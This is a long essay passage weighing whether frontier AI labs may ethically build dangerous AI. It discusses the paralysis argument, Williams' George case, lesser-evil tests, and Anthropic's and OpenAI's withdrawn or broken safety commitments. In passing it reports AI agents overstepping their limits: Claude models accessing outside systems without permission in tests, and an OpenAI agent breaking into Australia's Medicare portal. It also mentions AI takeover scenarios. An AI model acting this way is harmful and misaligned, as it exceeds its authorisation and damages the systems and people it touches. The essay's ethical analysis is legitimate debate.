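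Nanda compared such a lab to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. Pace answered that a surgeon who did this without asking the patient would be in court. Both are right about surgeons, so whether the operation is acceptable depends heavily on consent. Doctors do operate on unconscious patients in an emergency, assuming the patient would agree, and a lab might argue that it can't ask eight billion people either. But the public, unlike an unconscious patient, can respond. A lab can tell the public and governments how large it thinks the risk is and find out whether they want it to continue.

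Pace thought it might be only "morally murky" for a company to build a potential doomsday machine if it loudly said so, told the world to shut down the whole industry, and lobbied hard for a shutdown. Another commenter explained that such a company would be doing something like asking for consent. Nanda found this standard reasonable, though he doubted that governments' decisions often reflect what informed citizens want.

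Adam Scholl, another participant, guessed that there would be riots around the world if people learned what the labs were doing. Somebody pointed out that technology leaders had already announced the danger and nobody had rioted. That is some evidence against Scholl's prediction, but it doesn't show that people agreed to what the labs are doing, since many of them may not have believed the warning.

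The hardest disagreement to resolve was over whether the existence of rivals affects whether building dangerous AI is wrong. Nanda argued that Bob lives if nobody murders him, but if one lab stops, another may build the same thing and everyone may die anyway. Pace replied that when several people are plotting to murder Bob, nobody else gains the right to try first with a slightly worse aim. He also objected to treating AGI as inevitable, comparing this to a general who says war is bound to come and so never takes responsibility for starting one. Governments, he argued, could ban large training runs.

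A third commenter tried to construct a case in which joining the plot would help. Three competent hitmen are after Bob, and the only way to save him is to hire a fourth who shoots badly, because the others will run away when the shooting starts. Samin's answer was to call the police. He also joked that in the AI version, whoever hires the bad shot gets "infinite gold" if Bob survives. A plan to endanger people for their own good deserves more suspicion when the planner stands to make a fortune from it.

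Pace's deeper reason for keeping to rules is that people are bad at predicting consequences, especially when they have found a clever argument for doing something terrible. This is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence from a lab than from someone who proposes to do nothing dangerous. But if a rule is justified by its results, it has to be judged by them, as Nanda insisted. If careful people always stand aside while careless people build dangerous AI, the rule could fail to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent.

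### A million expected deaths

In a separate discussion, Buck Shlegeris of the safety research organisation Redwood Research said he suspected that Anthropic was responsible, in expectation, for more than a million deaths of people now alive. The expected number of deaths is the number of people who might die multiplied by the chance that they will. With eight billion people alive, even a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to a million expected deaths.

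The figure is low by the standards of people who fear AI, even if it sounds wild. A 10% chance of human extinction comes to 800 million expected deaths, so Anthropic would reach a million if it were responsible for 1/800 of that risk. In the invented example, the lab's 3% comes to 240 million. Shlegeris was thinking mainly of three ways Anthropic could contribute to such deaths: its own systems might kill billions of people while taking over, other developments might build such systems with research secrets stolen from Anthropic, or thieves might take its models and use them in enormous wars.

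Shlegeris's figure counts the deaths Anthropic may cause without subtracting the deaths it may prevent. Someone who cares only about consequences would want the net number. Shlegeris was addressing people who think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and who would therefore want to know how many deaths Anthropic may cause, however many it may prevent.

A commenter replied that this was "just the paralysis argument", because anyone who reasoned that way would have to avoid doing almost anything.

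### Would the same reasoning forbid driving to the shops?

*The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) begins with a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. The trip slightly delays other drivers, a few of whom were going to conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child may be born. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that anyone who affects about 700,000 days of other people's lives, however slightly, has probably changed who gets born. The new person will affect other people too. Over the centuries, one trip may cause a great many fatal accidents and prevent about as many others.

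If harms and benefits count equally, these effects cancel out and the driver can decide based on how much the milk is worth. But most people who believe in constraints think that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them. Suppose a death one causes counts twice as much as a life one saves. A trip that causes a thousand deaths and saves a thousand lives then scores minus a thousand, and the milk is worth too little to make up the difference. Staying at home scores better because the driver merely allows the deaths that follow. So the driver should stay at home and, as far as possible, do nothing.

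MacAskill and Mogensen make the same point with a pair of magic dice. Anyone who rolls them gets a dollar. A low roll also saves a stranger's life, and a high roll kills a stranger. Most people who accept constraints would refuse to roll, yet MacAskill and Mogensen argue that these people take similar gambles every day. MacAskill and Mogensen present this as a problem for the moral views that lead to it, not as a reason to do nothing, and they think the best way out is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future.

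This helps the lab somewhat, because people who condemn it for imposing a risk need to explain why they may drive to the shops. The obvious explanation is that nobody can foresee whom the driver will harm or how, whereas people at the labs describe in detail how their systems might kill everyone. MacAskill and Mogensen don't think foresight can make so much moral difference, because it comes in degrees and there is no single probability below which a risk stops mattering. They imagine a button that gives whoever presses it a small benefit and has a tiny chance of killing one person. Even if that chance is small enough to ignore, someone about to press the button should reconsider on learning that it might kill a million people instead.

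The more people an act might kill, the smaller the risk anyone may ignore. A lab's worst case is the death of everyone, so this counts against the lab more than the driver. Shlegeris accepted that his charge resembled the paralysis argument but thought it was a bit stronger than usual in this case. He seems right. A believer in constraints may struggle to say exactly why driving is permissible, but a theory is missing something if it can't distinguish driving to buy milk from building something its own makers fear might kill everyone.

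MacAskill and Mogensen also consider a defence that suits a lab better. The trip to the supermarket leaves nobody worse off in expectation, because it is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. A lab could make a stronger claim if it cut everybody's chance of dying from 28% to 27%. Each person would then be better off by their own standards, so it is hard to see who could object.

MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that this is enough, and adapt a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to get a larger number of patients to hospital alive. Everyone in the town is equally likely to need the ambulance or to be in its way, so everyone is safer if the town buys it. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong to use the ambulance.

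Their verdict is not obviously right. If the townspeople understood the ambulance and voted for it, they would have a good answer to anyone who called it murder. It would be much harder to defend a private company that sent out such ambulances because its own calculations showed everyone would be safer. A frontier lab is more like the company than the town, and well-informed outsiders dispute its calculations.

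### Causing a harm and taking part in one

The commenter who raised the paralysis argument later added that Shlegeris's charge was also weak because most of Anthropic's employees are not causing the possible deaths, only taking part in a process that might cause them. How far this excuses an employee is a separate question from how far it excuses the company, which decides what to build and when to release it.

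For Anthropic, the answer depends on which of the dangers Shlegeris had in mind occurs. If a system that Anthropic trained kills people on its own initiative, Anthropic caused their deaths as directly as a carmaker causes deaths when its cars' brakes fail, and there is no other person to blame. If thieves steal the model and use it in a war, the thieves chose to kill. If a rival rushes to keep up with Anthropic and builds a system that kills people, Anthropic took part in the race that led to the deaths, but the rival built the system.

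MacAskill and Mogensen argue that people who make a harm possible aren't excused because someone else chose to commit it. They think an arms dealer should refuse to sell weapons to a dictator who will use them on civilians, even if the dealer knows that a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale instead. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a reply to them, accepts this but calls for a narrower idea of causing than making something possible. People blame the arms dealer, but they don't blame every supply chain that a murder depended on. Likewise, a person's parents caused their birth by marrying, but their mother's schoolteacher did not cause it.

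A lab's effect on its rivals falls between the cases of the dealer and the schoolteacher. A lab arms its rivals directly if it publishes dangerous work or guards its models badly. Otherwise, it is more like an arms shop whose success pushes the shop next door to sell to anyone. Because this effect is easy to foresee, it is a reason to blame the lab, but a weaker one than if the lab's own product killed people. The constraint therefore applies most clearly to the system the lab itself builds, and having many competitors doesn't exempt the lab from it.

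### George and the weapons laboratory

Arms dealers commonly excuse their work by saying that someone worse would do it if they didn't. Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, tests this excuse with the case of George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain is harming his wife and small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague replies that the research will continue regardless, and that the job will go to someone without such scruples who will probably pursue it with more enthusiasm.

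According to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will progress more slowly. Williams doubts this. He thinks utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses and the enthusiast speeds up the research, utilitarianism counts the extra progress against George just as if he had made it himself. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes, calls this "negative responsibility" and explains that Williams thinks it makes people responsible for too much.

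The philosopher Jonathan Glover takes the other side. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish version of his paper on this kind of excuse, Glover (2003) describes a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover defends judging such acts by their consequences. If George's refusal would only give the job to a keener chemist, then by this standard refusing does no good, even if it keeps George from doing the work himself.

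Whatever one thinks of George's choice, a lab is in a different position. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, so George keeps the enthusiast out by filling it. Anthropic's founders left one lab, which replaced them and carried on, and opened another. A new lab can displace a worse one only indirectly, by taking its staff, customers or investors, or by reaching some dangerous capability first. The excuse of keeping out someone worse therefore fits a person who takes a job at an existing lab better than one who founds a new lab. It is also a somewhat better fit for a lab deciding whether to close than for the founders, because rivals would hire many of the closed lab's researchers.

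Williams also considers whether George would set a bad example, and thinks this hardly matters because too few people would hear about his decision. That reasoning doesn't apply to the founders of a leading lab, because people throughout the AI industry watch them and may copy their excuse.

Williams's other case is more favourable to the lab. Jim, a visitor to a South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams thinks Jim may well be right to shoot the captive, but he objects to a theory on which this is obvious. The captive would have died anyway, and all twenty are begging Jim to accept, whereas nobody has begged the labs to build superintelligence as a rescue.

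### Is building it the lesser evil?

If Jim is right to shoot, he has what philosophers call a lesser-evil justification, which means he does something normally forbidden to prevent something much worse. Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers attach similar conditions to this defence. The harm prevented must be much greater than the harm done, there must be no less harmful way to prevent it, and there must be good evidence that the act will work. The defence is also weaker for someone who helped create the emergency.

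| Condition | Jim | A safety-minded frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents much more harm than it does | Yes, nineteen people live | Doubtful, since experts disagree about whether it lowers total risk |
| Has no less harmful way to do it | Yes, the captain offers no other choice | Partly, since some of its work needs frontier models and some does not |
| Has good evidence that it will work | Yes, if the captain keeps his word | Weak, since it must get ahead or influence its rivals |
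| Did not help to create the emergency | Yes | Often no, since its own work adds to the race |

The invented figures show how demanding the first condition is. With the lab in the race, other companies account for 24 percentage points of risk (an 80% chance of being first multiplied by a 30% risk), compared with 28 without it. The lab therefore cuts the risk from other companies by four points and adds three of its own. That is like killing three strangers to save four, which few people who accept lesser-evil justifications would allow.

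A defender can answer that this comparison is unfair, because the three strangers die for the sake of the four, whereas the lab endangers the same people it protects. The lab is then more like Nanda's surgeon, who offers an operation that has a 3% chance of killing the patient but cuts the risk from the disease by four percentage points. Many patients would accept that. But the surgeon would have to ask them first, and would need good evidence for both numbers. If the operation cut the risk from the disease by only two points, it would do more harm than good.

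A lab can meet the conditions in principle, but no frontier lab clearly meets them now. A lab would have a much stronger case if it faced one identifiable rival about to build something plainly worse, had a tested way of preventing the disaster, and had its government's agreement to the plan. The labs instead rely on a general expectation that someone less careful will build dangerous AI if they don't.

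### Why Carlsmith does not ask Anthropic to stop alone

Carlsmith's position is unusual because he accepts most of the charge and still took the job at Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's whole future in double digits. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person, and he supports efforts to make sure none ever can. He doesn't think anyone, including Anthropic, has a plan for building superintelligence that a prudent civilisation would accept.

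He also rejects the defence that serious benefits such as better medicine and faster growth justify a risk this large when people understand so little about making such systems safe. He thinks this is probably true even for someone who is entirely selfish, since waiting at least a few years for better safety research would improve that person's own prospects. If he is right, a lab can't claim that the public would obviously consent, because people who want the cures would have reason to ask for a delay.

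Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification left is that someone else might otherwise develop superintelligence. He warns that people can also use this as a bad excuse when they really want to take part. He also points out that governments and companies could, in principle, solve the problem by coordinating to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand it far better. It doesn't follow that Anthropic should shut down by itself today, since everyone else would still be building.

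It is consistent to want a rule that binds everybody but decline to follow it alone. Nanda, for example, wants countries to give up nuclear weapons together but doesn't want one country to disarm while its enemies keep theirs. Pace was unsure, and thought disarming alone might be the ethical choice if nuclear winter seriously threatened human survival.

But comparing AI labs to countries with missiles makes the labs look better than they should. A country's missiles can protect it by deterring an attack, without ever being fired. Samin pointed out that AI companies build systems in order to use them, and earn more each time they build a bigger one. A lab that stops loses its business, but it doesn't become easier to attack than anyone else. Stopping leaves people less protected only if the lab's systems, research or influence would have defended them against a careless rival's AI, which may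 be true, but the lab has to show that it is.

Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?*, tries to state a general rule for such cases. He starts from the idea that people shouldn't do things that would be bad if everyone did them, which explains why nobody should assassinate even a terrible elected leader. But it would be disastrous for Ukraine alone to abolish its army, even though it would be wonderful if every country did. So he adds an exception for rules that have broken down so badly that anyone who follows them will lose to an enemy who doesn't. He doesn't think this exception would entitle him to spread misinformation, even if he lost 10% of his subscribers to other bloggers who do.

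Alexander applies this to people who support the least irresponsible AI companies and finds that they break no such rule, partly because so many people already work for or invest in AI companies. He is somewhat uncomfortable that the same reasoning would let someone become a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the others. For the labs themselves, his test leads back to Carlsmith's justification. If a lab would lose only its customers by stopping, it is like the blogger and should stop, but if stopping would put everyone in more danger, it is more like Ukraine.

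### What if the labs all reason alike?

Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, conceded that his critics had a point if people should choose as though they were choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. That principle could also undermine the labs' excuse that they should keep building because others will. When Anthropic reaches this conclusion, safety-minded people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are probably reaching it for the same reason. If all the labs would prefer to end the race, the principle implies that each of them should stop.

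Carlsmith replies that some of the companies in the race, and some that might join, apparently don't want to end it. They would keep racing whatever anyone else did. Their choices don't depend on the kind of reasoning that Anthropic follows, so Anthropic can't choose on their behalf, even in this extended sense. If Anthropic stopped to follow a policy that these companies would never adopt, they would still race.

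This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic should behave as if its choice could end the race, but it doesn't settle what the more conscientious labs should do together. Suppose there are five labs. Four would stop if all the others did, and the fifth never will. Each of the four can truthfully say that stopping alone would not end the race. But if they reason alike, they are choosing between a race with five labs and a race with one, and the fifth may be much slower without the others' discoveries to copy and their products to attract investment. In 2025, one participant in Samin's thread guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later. The participant assumed that everyone else was mostly following those three or pursuing dead ends, so a stronger group of followers would make the delay shorter.

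Even if the other labs are building only because the fifth won't stop, they have a reason to keep up with it, but not to go faster than it does. If it is a year behind them, they could spend that year on safety before it overtook them. Samin proposed a similar standard for a responsible lab, which would release models only as good as its leading competitor's, immediately after the competitor did. It would also have to lobby for regulation and have dependable governance. He didn't think any existing lab met the standard.

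A lab might object that it needs a lead to have any influence, or to finish its safety work before the fifth lab catches up. That could justify having a lead if the lab is willing to use it up by waiting. It can't justify extending the lead indefinitely, because the lab would then be setting the pace of AI development and no longer replacing another lab.

Carlsmith's position therefore holds only if some other developer would go ahead regardless and get far enough to be dangerous. A lab that relies on it should be able to name that developer and give evidence. Otherwise every company can cite the others as its reason to build. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders worried about OpenAI. If each company would have stopped had the others done so, all of them could be sincere about their motives without having a good reason to build.

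### What the justification requires of a lab

A lab that builds only because others would has to say so. Samin argued that if people at Anthropic believe this, they should state it publicly and ask the US government to prevent everyone, including Anthropic, from building something with a double-digit chance of killing everybody. Anthropic has done some of this. It endorsed the employees' letter, and Amodei wants a law that would slow every frontier company. But he has also called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. A lab that thinks a pause is infeasible can still justify building on the grounds that others would build anyway. If Amodei thinks a pause would be undesirable even if everybody joined it, he needs another reason for building, and Carlsmith doesn't think there is a good one.

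The same applies to the other labs. Altman's early case for OpenAI was that someone other than Google should develop advanced AI first, so by that reasoning OpenAI should stop if Google and everyone else did. Hassabis has said it might be best to pause as superintelligence gets near, and Google DeepMind would then have to be willing to do so.

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that a rule against causing great harm binds only people who think their act is likely to cause it. On that view, Anthropic's leaders have the least excuse because they say openly that AI might kill everybody, while leaders who laugh at the idea break no rule. A commenter objected that such rules are meant to coordinate people who disagree, including about the facts. It would be more sensible to ask what a lab's leaders ought to believe on the evidence they have.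 Otherwise a lab could escape the rule by not looking into the risk.

Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic should, as well as being honest, be ready to join the right kind of effort to stop everyone from building dangerous AI, and meanwhile be extremely careful about how much risk its own work adds. He also thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. He doesn't say how to recognise that time. One sign would be that the lab's own systems had become a bigger danger than whatever its departure would let others do. Another would be a lead so long that no rival was likely to build the same thing soon.

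He wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would stop if this were right, given the commercial pressure to continue. His doubt matters because the case for letting a lab continue depends on its willingness to stop once its excuse no longer holds. A promise to stop if named rivals did the same, with outsiders checking all of them, would be good evidence of that willingness. It would also require little sacrifice from a company that was building only because of those rivals.

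The company's leaders would need to be able to keep the promise. One reader of Carlsmith's essay asked whether investors would replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. Another answered that, as of November 2024, the trust set up to protect Anthropic's mission controlled three of the five board seats, so the investors could not replace him by themselves. But a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's powers and then replace the board.

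## Which acts of a lab can be condemned whatever its total effect?

Someone who thinks Anthropic makes the world safer overall can still condemn particular things it has done. Similarly, a hospital that hides a botched operation from a patient has wronged that patient, even if its survival rates are excellent. Such a complaint is strongest when the act broke a promise, misled people, or did harm that the lab's good work didn't require.

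Researchers take jobs at a lab, regulators hold back and investors put in money partly because they rely on its promises. If the lab may drop a promise whenever it calculates that this would reduce total risk, the promise is useless to anyone who doesn't already trust its calculations. People can release a lab from a promise, and an emergency can excuse breaking one. Even then, the lab should say that it is dropping the promise, preferably before anyone else relies on it.

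Misleading people also makes a lab's total effect harder to judge, because outsiders depend on the lab for much of the evidence. If a lab hides an accident, outsiders' estimates of whether it does more good than harm will be wrong, so the lab can hardly use those estimates to excuse hiding the accident. A lab can mislead without lying, either by staying silent or by making a true statement that leaves out the important part.

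The test of whether the harm was necessary comes from the lesser-evil defence, which justifies only as much harm as the good requires. Suppose a lab does 50 units of good and also does something needless that causes 5 units of harm. Its net effect is 45 units of good, but it would have been 50 without the needless act, so the lab can't defend that act by pointing to its net effect.

### Nathan Calvin's list and Dario Amodei's

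In October 2026 Amodei tried to answer complaints of this kind by pointing to Anthropic's overall record. A draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress had just leaked, and Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the company's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied on X two days later with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Calvin had also listed nine things, all from the previous year, which Mowshowitz reprints with a summary of what Amodei said about each.

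| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business |
| Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| Heavy spending of computing power on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business |
| Dropping the commitment to pause alone | Defended, because the company needs flexibility |
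| A second, weaker safety framework, with nothing binding about models used inside the company | Defended, for the same reason |
| A letter to Congress playing down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders | Conceded, could have been handled better |
| The comment that "you can't do safety from second place" | Conceded, could have been handled better |
| The draft bill | Conceded, could have been handled better |

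It makes sense to judge Anthropic by its total effect when the complaint is about chips, computing deals or the use of Claude in research. Anthropic does these things fairly openly, and they break no promise unless it once promised to stay behind the frontier. People object to them because they speed up AI, so Amodei can reasonably reply by pointing to things that make AI safer.

But Amodei's list doesn't establish Anthropic's total effect. Besides the Mythos delay, the biological filters and SB 53, he cited his June essay arguing that the government should be able to block model releases, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February. He also cited the company's support for export controls on chips, which annoyed business partners it depends on, its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, its long public reports on its models, and a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public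 benefit fund. Amodei wrote that such acts "far outweigh" the ones on Calvin's list.

He had picked them because they cost Anthropic money as well as helping safety, but the amount of money a lab gives up is a poor measure of how much safer it made anyone. Anthropic may have lost a lot of revenue by turning away Chinese customers, yet Constantin notes that by October the company was saying a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. GLM-5.3 might have caught up sooner if Anthropic had sold to everyone, but the amount of lost revenue doesn't show whether it would have.

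The letter to Congress raises a different kind of complaint. Anthropic had reported that Claude models gained access to outside systems without permission during controlled tests, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentions. In the letter, the company blamed a misconfiguration and told lawmakers not to read the incidents as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this account. Lawmakers who believed the letter would have been less worried than they should have been while deciding how to regulate Anthropic. Correcting the letter repairs at least part of that harm, and a detailed report on the incidents would too if the same lawmakers read it. The public reports are therefore the only item on Amodei's list that bears on this charge; blocking requests for bioweapons doesn't repair the harm.

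Amodei took responsibility for the letter, the comment and the draft bill. Mowshowitz gathers that Amodei doesn't think a company should aim to make no errors. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but one would expect some honest mistakes to hurt the company, and all of these favoured Anthropic. The letter made its accident look less alarming, the comment made its lead look more important, and Calvin thought the bill would make its models harder to block. This is only weak evidence of bias, because Calvin chose the examples and had no reason to include mistakes that hurt Anthropic.

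The draft bill is the hardest of the conceded items to judge. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that it might have made a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block such a model. He added that some members of Congress won't pass a bill unless it limits state or federal regulation (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If so, getting a federal law required some concession, but it may not have required one this large. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft, which suggests that the company hadn't needed everything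 in it.

Amodei argued from totals again in his November essay. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "made many mistakes" but that its track record "validates the overall strategy". Even if he is right about the strategy, that doesn't excuse the mistakes. They may even be worse on his own theory, because if rivals copy Anthropic's good practices to compete for staff and customers, they can also copy its bad ones when those are cheaper.

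### The promise to pause

Amodei defended the February 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy outright. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) explains that under the original policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if that meant pausing while its competitors carried on. Amodei spoke of this with pride before the revision. In a conversation transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the company's commitments had "held up pretty well" and contrasted this with how some other companies had behaved.

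Under the revised policy, Anthropic will consider delaying development if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic said it changed the policy because developers with weaker protections could set the pace if it alone stopped. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief scientist, told Time that the change was not a U-turn.

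Anthropic can argue that it didn't break a promise, because the old policy included a procedure for changing it and the company announced and explained the change. The timing is suspicious because Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models that same month, but that doesn't show that the old rules would have required a pause.

However, a promise to pause even if rivals don't is only useful when rivals keep going. Anthropic dropped the promise because of the situation it was written for, which anyone could have foreseen in 2023. The company might say it had hoped that other labs or governments would adopt similar rules before that happened. The promise would then have been sincere, but people who relied on it couldn't have known that it depended on this hope. "Withdrawn" is more accurate than "broken", but withdrawing a promise can still wrong people. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because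 of the commitment to pause can resign, but can't undo two years of work.

If a reckless rival were just behind, Anthropic might do more harm by keeping its promise and stopping alone than by breaking it. That is an argument for an exception in such cases, but the company's change went further. Even when Anthropic is ahead and thinks continuing would make a catastrophe materially more likely, it now promises only to consider a delay. It could have promised to delay in that case without giving less careful developers the lead.

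According to Common Dreams, Amodei has since said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This assurance is much weaker than the old one because outsiders cannot know what Anthropic believes. They could compare the old policy with published test results and argue that it was time to pause.

A lab can also be judged on how it describes its policies. When Anthropic defended itself against Coxon's accusations in September, it pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM reported "sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards". That description is accurate but incomplete, and few readers would have guessed from it that the company had removed its commitment to slow down unilaterally seven months earlier.

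Anthropic handled some earlier changes less openly. In its first policy, it promised to define the tests for its fourth safety level before training models at the third. It dropped the promise in October 2024 and acknowledged the change only in the notes to a later version. In May 2025, a week before it released the first model that needed third-level protections, it narrowed the security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by employees with access to the model. Carlsmith mentions both complaints and thinks the choices may have been reasonable, though he had not looked into them in detail. They may well have been, but a company that changes its safety rules just before they apply should announce this prominently rather than only in a list of changes.

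The second framework on Calvin's list is a separate document that Anthropic wrote to meet the requirements of SB 53. Its terms are weaker than those of Anthropic's own policy, so the stricter terms remain voluntary. Anthropic did this publicly and broke no promise. A lawyer would have reason to advise it, since a strict legal document turns every small slip into a violation. But it shows that Anthropic was less willing to be bound by its policy than readers might have thought.

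### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

The argument over the release of Claude 3 was partly about what Amodei had told people beforehand. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to him that the company had committed not to advance the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, had much the same impression: Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for research but release only second-best ones, waiting for somebody else to raise the standard first. Some Anthropic employees later said this had never been an explicit policy, only what the company was generally trying to do at the time.

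Nobody has produced a written promise. Amodei may have said something careful that his listeners took for a commitment because they wanted one. He may have made a sincere commitment and later changed his mind. Or he may have chosen words that would reassure an investor without binding the company. Two people heard the same thing, which makes a simple mishearing less likely, but they moved in the same circles and had similar hopes, so they could have made the same mistake.

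Carlsmith thinks that if Anthropic made a commitment and broke it, that was bad and a reason to expect less of its future safety commitments. But he regards the company's early restraint as sincere, and thinks that benefiting from a sincere reluctance is different from breaking a promise, even if other considerations later overcame that reluctance.

He is right about that, but Anthropic could have been sincere in 2022 and still have misled people later. Carlsmith himself finds it plausible that the company gained credibility with investors and safety-minded people by encouraging the impression that it would hold back. Once Anthropic decided not to hold back, those people were relying on something that was no longer true, and the company owed them a correction. It could have answered most of this complaint by announcing, before Claude 3, that it now meant to compete at the frontier. Such an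 announcement is hard to find, perhaps because it would have lost the company some goodwill.

Knowing the total effect of Claude 3's release would not settle this dispute. Suppose the release was good for the world because it gave a careful company more influence. Moskovitz could agree and still object that he had invested in a company with a different plan.

### Gag clauses and a television interview

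Anthropic used to ask some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that they had signed. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had used similar agreements and, worse, had threatened to take back equity that people had already earned. That July, Habryka of LessWrong said publicly that Anthropic had such agreements too.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company was removing the clauses and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka said that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade people to mention them. Neel Nanda, who had signed one before he went to Google DeepMind, confirmed that his did so explicitly. Carlsmith thinks the agreements were bad and that McCandlish's comment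 was misleading, though McCandlish later clarified it.

This is the clearest case against Anthropic under these tests. The company did not need to silence former staff to study alignment or support regulation. The clauses also made it harder for outsiders to judge the company, because former staff are among the few people who know what happens inside and can talk about it. With those people silenced, the lack of public complaints was an unreliable sign of good conduct. Anthropic has stopped using the agreements and released people from them, which is the right remedy, but it did so after OpenAI's agreements had been discovered and around the time that Habryka exposed Anthropic's.

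Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related complaint about how Amodei describes the danger. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) says that Amodei changed the subject by insisting that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, and that Coxon almost immediately denied this. Amodei's closest answer to the question was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

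Amodei may be more optimistic than Hubinger, and people often dodge questions on television. But a candid answer about the chance of extinction matters more when a company justifies its work by saying that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, because the public can't push for a law that would stop everybody if the people who know most about the danger play it down. Soares says he isn't confident whether it is moral to build superintelligence because one expects to do it more safely than others would, but he is confident that anybody who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, Amodei's proposals for legislation count in his favour and the interview counts against him.

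Amodei's remark about Coxon is easier to judge because he was describing another person's opinion, and that person said he had got it wrong. If it was an honest mistake, he should correct it as publicly as he made it.

### OpenAI's pledge and Google's late paperwork

OpenAI provides a plainer case of a broken promise. In July 2023 it announced a new team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same month, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

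OpenAI had some grounds to argue that it had not broken the pledge, because the computing power was to be spread over four years and the company never explained exactly how it would count the 20%. It also said other teams would continue the work. But the pledge is hard to describe as merely late, since OpenAI broke up the team that was going to use the computing power and has not published figures showing that it went to similar work elsewhere. This is a clearer breach than anything on Calvin's list, because OpenAI named an amount and a purpose and never announced that it was withdrawing the offer. Researchers may well have joined the team because of the pledge, and it would not matter to them if OpenAI could show that the same chips had done more good by making ChatGPT better at medicine.

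In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". These judgments are compatible. A breach that does little damage barely changes OpenAI's total effect, but a government still needs to know about any break-in to its health systems, if only to check that the damage was minor.

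How badly OpenAI behaved depends on when it found out. If it knew in June, it left Australians for three months with a false belief about the security of their data. If it found out in September, it hid nothing in those months, and the complaint is that it let an agent run without noticing what the agent was doing. By the middle of October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Publishing them deserves credit and helps outsiders judge the company, but it doesn't excuse any delay in telling the Australian government.

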